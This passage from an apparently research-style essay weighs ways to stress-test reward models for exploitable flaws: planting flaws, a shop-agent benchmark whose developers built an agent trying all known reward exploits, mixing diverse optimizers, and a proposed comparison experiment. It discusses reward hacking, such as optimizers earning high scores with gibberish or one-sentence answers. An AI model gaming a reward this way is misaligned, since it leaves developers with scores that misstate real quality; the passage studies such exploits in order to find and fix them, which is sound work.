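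Planted flaws make a clean result more informative. If the optimizers together find all of 30 separately planted flaws, the formula from *HERALD* gives a 95% upper limit of about 9.5% on the share they would miss. This limit applies only to flaws like the planted ones, so finding 30 obvious bonuses for mentioning a city would show very little.

*StoreBench* (2026), which tests AI agents in a simulated online shop, distinguishes the claim that no current model exploits a reward from the claim that no optimizer could benefit from doing so. Its developers searched 756 trials and the code for exploits, fixed each one they found and kept an automatic test for it. They also built an agent that tries all the known exploits. After the repairs, this agent averaged 0.04, while honest trading strategies averaged between 0.46 and 0.76. These results support the claim that the known exploits no longer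 help an agent, but they can't rule out unknown ones. Developers of a reward model could keep a similar collection of exploits and rerun it after every repair.

### One stronger optimizer or better data

Testers of reward models can't know in advance which optimizer will be strongest, which is a reason to divide the 1,000 GPU-hours among several. If they could know, there would be a stronger case for using all the hours on that one, since AutoAttack's strongest attack usually did nearly as well as all four together.

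There is also evidence that changing what an optimizer optimizes can help more than improving the optimizer itself. Croce and Hein compared versions of PGD on 43 classifiers, using the same number of iterations for each. With the usual loss, a better rule for choosing step sizes lowered average robust accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0%. Changing the loss as well lowered it to 48.5%. In fuzzing, Chen and colleagues got better results from a varied team of fuzzers than from any single type.

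The probability model shows when a second optimizer is worth its cost. Suppose the testers have run A once and can afford one more run. Running B leaves fewer flaws than repeating A if

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] < \mathbb{E}[\theta_A^2]$$

To be a better choice than a second run of A, B must be less likely than that run to miss the flaws A has already missed. This is possible even if B is much weaker overall. Suppose A misses 5% of the easy flaws, which make up 80% of the total, and 95% of the hard ones, while B misses half of each kind. A alone misses 23% of all flaws and B alone misses 50%, but two runs of A miss 18% and one run of each misses 11.5%. If B instead missed 99% of the hard flaws and still missed half of the easy ones, repeating A would be better.

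The inequality in Littlewood and colleagues' proof implies that a mixed pair never misses more flaws on average than two runs of the worse optimizer. Mixing therefore protects testers who don't know which optimizer is better. A mixed pair may still miss more than two runs of the better optimizer. The model also doesn't cover a single long run, which may reach flaws that two short runs can't.

The sceptic could also spend the money on better preference data. Some shortcuts are visible in labelled data before anyone trains a reward model, as *UNMASK* illustrates, and removing them early may be cheap. *RewardExplainer* fine-tuned three reward models on data built to counter the biases it had found. All three improved on two tests of bias and largely kept their general performance.

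But ordinary pairs of responses are unlikely to contain the gibberish or one-sentence answers that strong optimization produces. A developer who hasn't seen these exploits won't know to collect data against them. Better data and stress-testing are therefore partly complementary, and developers have to decide how to divide the money between them.

Software engineers have had a similar argument for decades. In *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini describe opponents of design diversity who say it is better to improve a single version, and supporters who call that claim unproven. Popov and Strigini observe that the two sides can't settle the matter rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity.

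For reward models, an experiment could settle much of it. Researchers would take ten or more reward models and spend the same amount on each of four approaches, counting both compute and human labour:

- five different optimizers;
- several runs of one optimizer, with varied seeds, settings and starting policies, and with each exploit blocked once found;
- one long run of that optimizer;
- new preference data, collected without any search for exploits.

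The researchers would have to choose the single optimizer by its results on other reward models, because choosing it after the test would give it an advantage that no tester has in practice.

Researchers could compare the three approaches that search by counting the distinct flaws each one finds, weighted by the harm they cause. To include the approach that only collects data, they would retrain a separate copy of the reward model on each of the four approaches' results. They would then attack the four retrained models with an optimizer that none of the approaches had used, and have people judge the responses without knowing which model had scored them. The best approach would be the one whose reward model still led to good answers under this attack.

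The number of reward models matters because the best search method can change with the target, as it did in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. If two methods were equally good, a given one would win on at least nine of ten independent reward models only about 1% of the time. A six-to-four result would not settle which method was better.
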